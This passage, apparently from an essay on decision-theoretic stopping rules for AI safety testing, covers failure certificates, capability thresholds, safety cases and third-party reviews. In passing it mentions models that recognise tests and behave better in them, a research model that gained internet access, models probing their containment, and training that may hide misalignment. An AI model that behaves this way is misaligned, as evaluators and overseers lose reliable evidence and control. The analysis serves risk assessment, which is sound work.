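A limit of 10% is much too high for catastrophic failures. Even if no session produces a failure, an ordinary fixed-sample test needs about 3 million sessions to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a failure is below one in a million. The certificate also requires test sessions that represent real use or differ from it in a known way. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the limit applies only to its behaviour under test, and hidden failures still keep p from falling below some level.

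### When precision and the decision disagree

All of these methods stop at a chosen precision or error rate without accounting for harm, benefit or delay, the weakness noted earlier in optstop. They can therefore end testing too early or too late for a release decision.

Suppose testers measure how often attackers can get dangerous help from a model. Release breaks even at a success rate of 20%, gains $50 million for each percentage point below that, and loses $50 million for each point above it. After 1,250 attempts, the estimate is 19%, with a credible interval from 16.6% to 21.4%. Under a rule that stops testing once the interval is less than 5 points wide, the test ends and the developer releases the model.

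Another 1,250 attempts would have about a 10% chance of moving the estimate above 20% and reversing the decision, which makes them worth about $1.9 million on average. If they take half a day, they cost $250,000 at the first example's rate of $500,000 a day, so the developer should keep testing.

Now suppose that 60 of the first 100 attempts succeed. The interval runs from 49% to 71%, more than four times as wide as the target, but all of it is far above 20%. The developer should withhold the model at once, because reaching the 5-point target would take about 1,700 more attempts and would almost certainly not change the decision.

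The certificate for unseen failures has the same limitation. Suppose a developer shows that at most 10% of sessions will contain a new type of failure, and expects a million sessions on the first day. Up to 100,000 sessions could then go wrong in a new way. If each failure does $10 of harm on average, the total is at most $1 million, which may be acceptable for a model that brings $5 million of benefit a day. At $1,000 each, the total could reach $100 million. Li, Hays and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for how much harm failures do, and that no sampling method can limit the expected harm if an extremely rare event can do unlimited damage.

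Fixed thresholds can also require the most testing when it matters least. The same researchers prove that if the true chance of a new failure is just below the threshold, the expected wait for a certificate can be arbitrarily long. Yet a system with a 9.9% chance of a new failure is hardly safer than one with a 10.1% chance. In Chernoff's problem, a developer who counts the cost of delay stops in such cases, because a wrong choice would do little harm.

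Anytime-valid methods cannot provide the threshold for stopping, but they are still useful to a developer who weighs these costs. Their estimates remain trustworthy when the developer stops for some other reason, such as a rise in the delay cost.

### What developers say ends testing

Anthropic compares its models against capability thresholds. A model reaches the first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

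A test result can also reach a risk threshold and still be inconclusive. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with higher risk. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between capable models and used simulated targets instead of people. It released Mythos 5.1 anyway. That may have been the right decision if a better test would have taken months, but the card's summary does not compare the value of such a test with the downside of waiting for it.

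Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that these decisions rest on judgement, though most turn out well. In one biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold but wanted to know what higher number would have shown that it had. Nobody can tell whether another test is worth running without knowing which results would change the decision.

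OpenAI relies more on reviews at each stage. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by the company in November 2026, introduces safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Unlike a single score, a safety case can take account of weak tests and strong safeguards together. Testing then ends when the reviewers accept the argument, so the result depends on how much doubt they tolerate.

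OpenAI has also stopped work in response to events. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. Because the second pause covered evaluation, OpenAI got no new test results on those models while it lasted. Like Project Glasswing, the pause mainly reduced the harm an unsafe model could do and left p unchanged.

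METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows why a low overall risk can be a weak reason to end testing. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In the stopping rule, H was low, while p and the detection rate remained uncertain. The same evidence would therefore support releasing a more capable model less strongly.

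More days of similar tests might not resolve that uncertainty. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying incidents inside the company and asking whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. Outsiders may still be unable to check the conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

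In some cases, the release schedule seems to have determined when testing ended. The UK AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch, which Anthropic called "fairly short notice". Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 4.6 within two weeks of giving Apollo access, and Apollo did not have time to complete a formal assessment. Test results can still change a release, as they did when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing.

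None of these criteria includes a delay cost, but any choice of when to stop implies one. In the 30-day example, stopping after eight clean days would be right only if each further day of delay cost about $47 million, more than nine times the $5 million assumed there. Outsiders would need the developer's estimates of H, the prior and the detection rate to do the same calculation for a real model.
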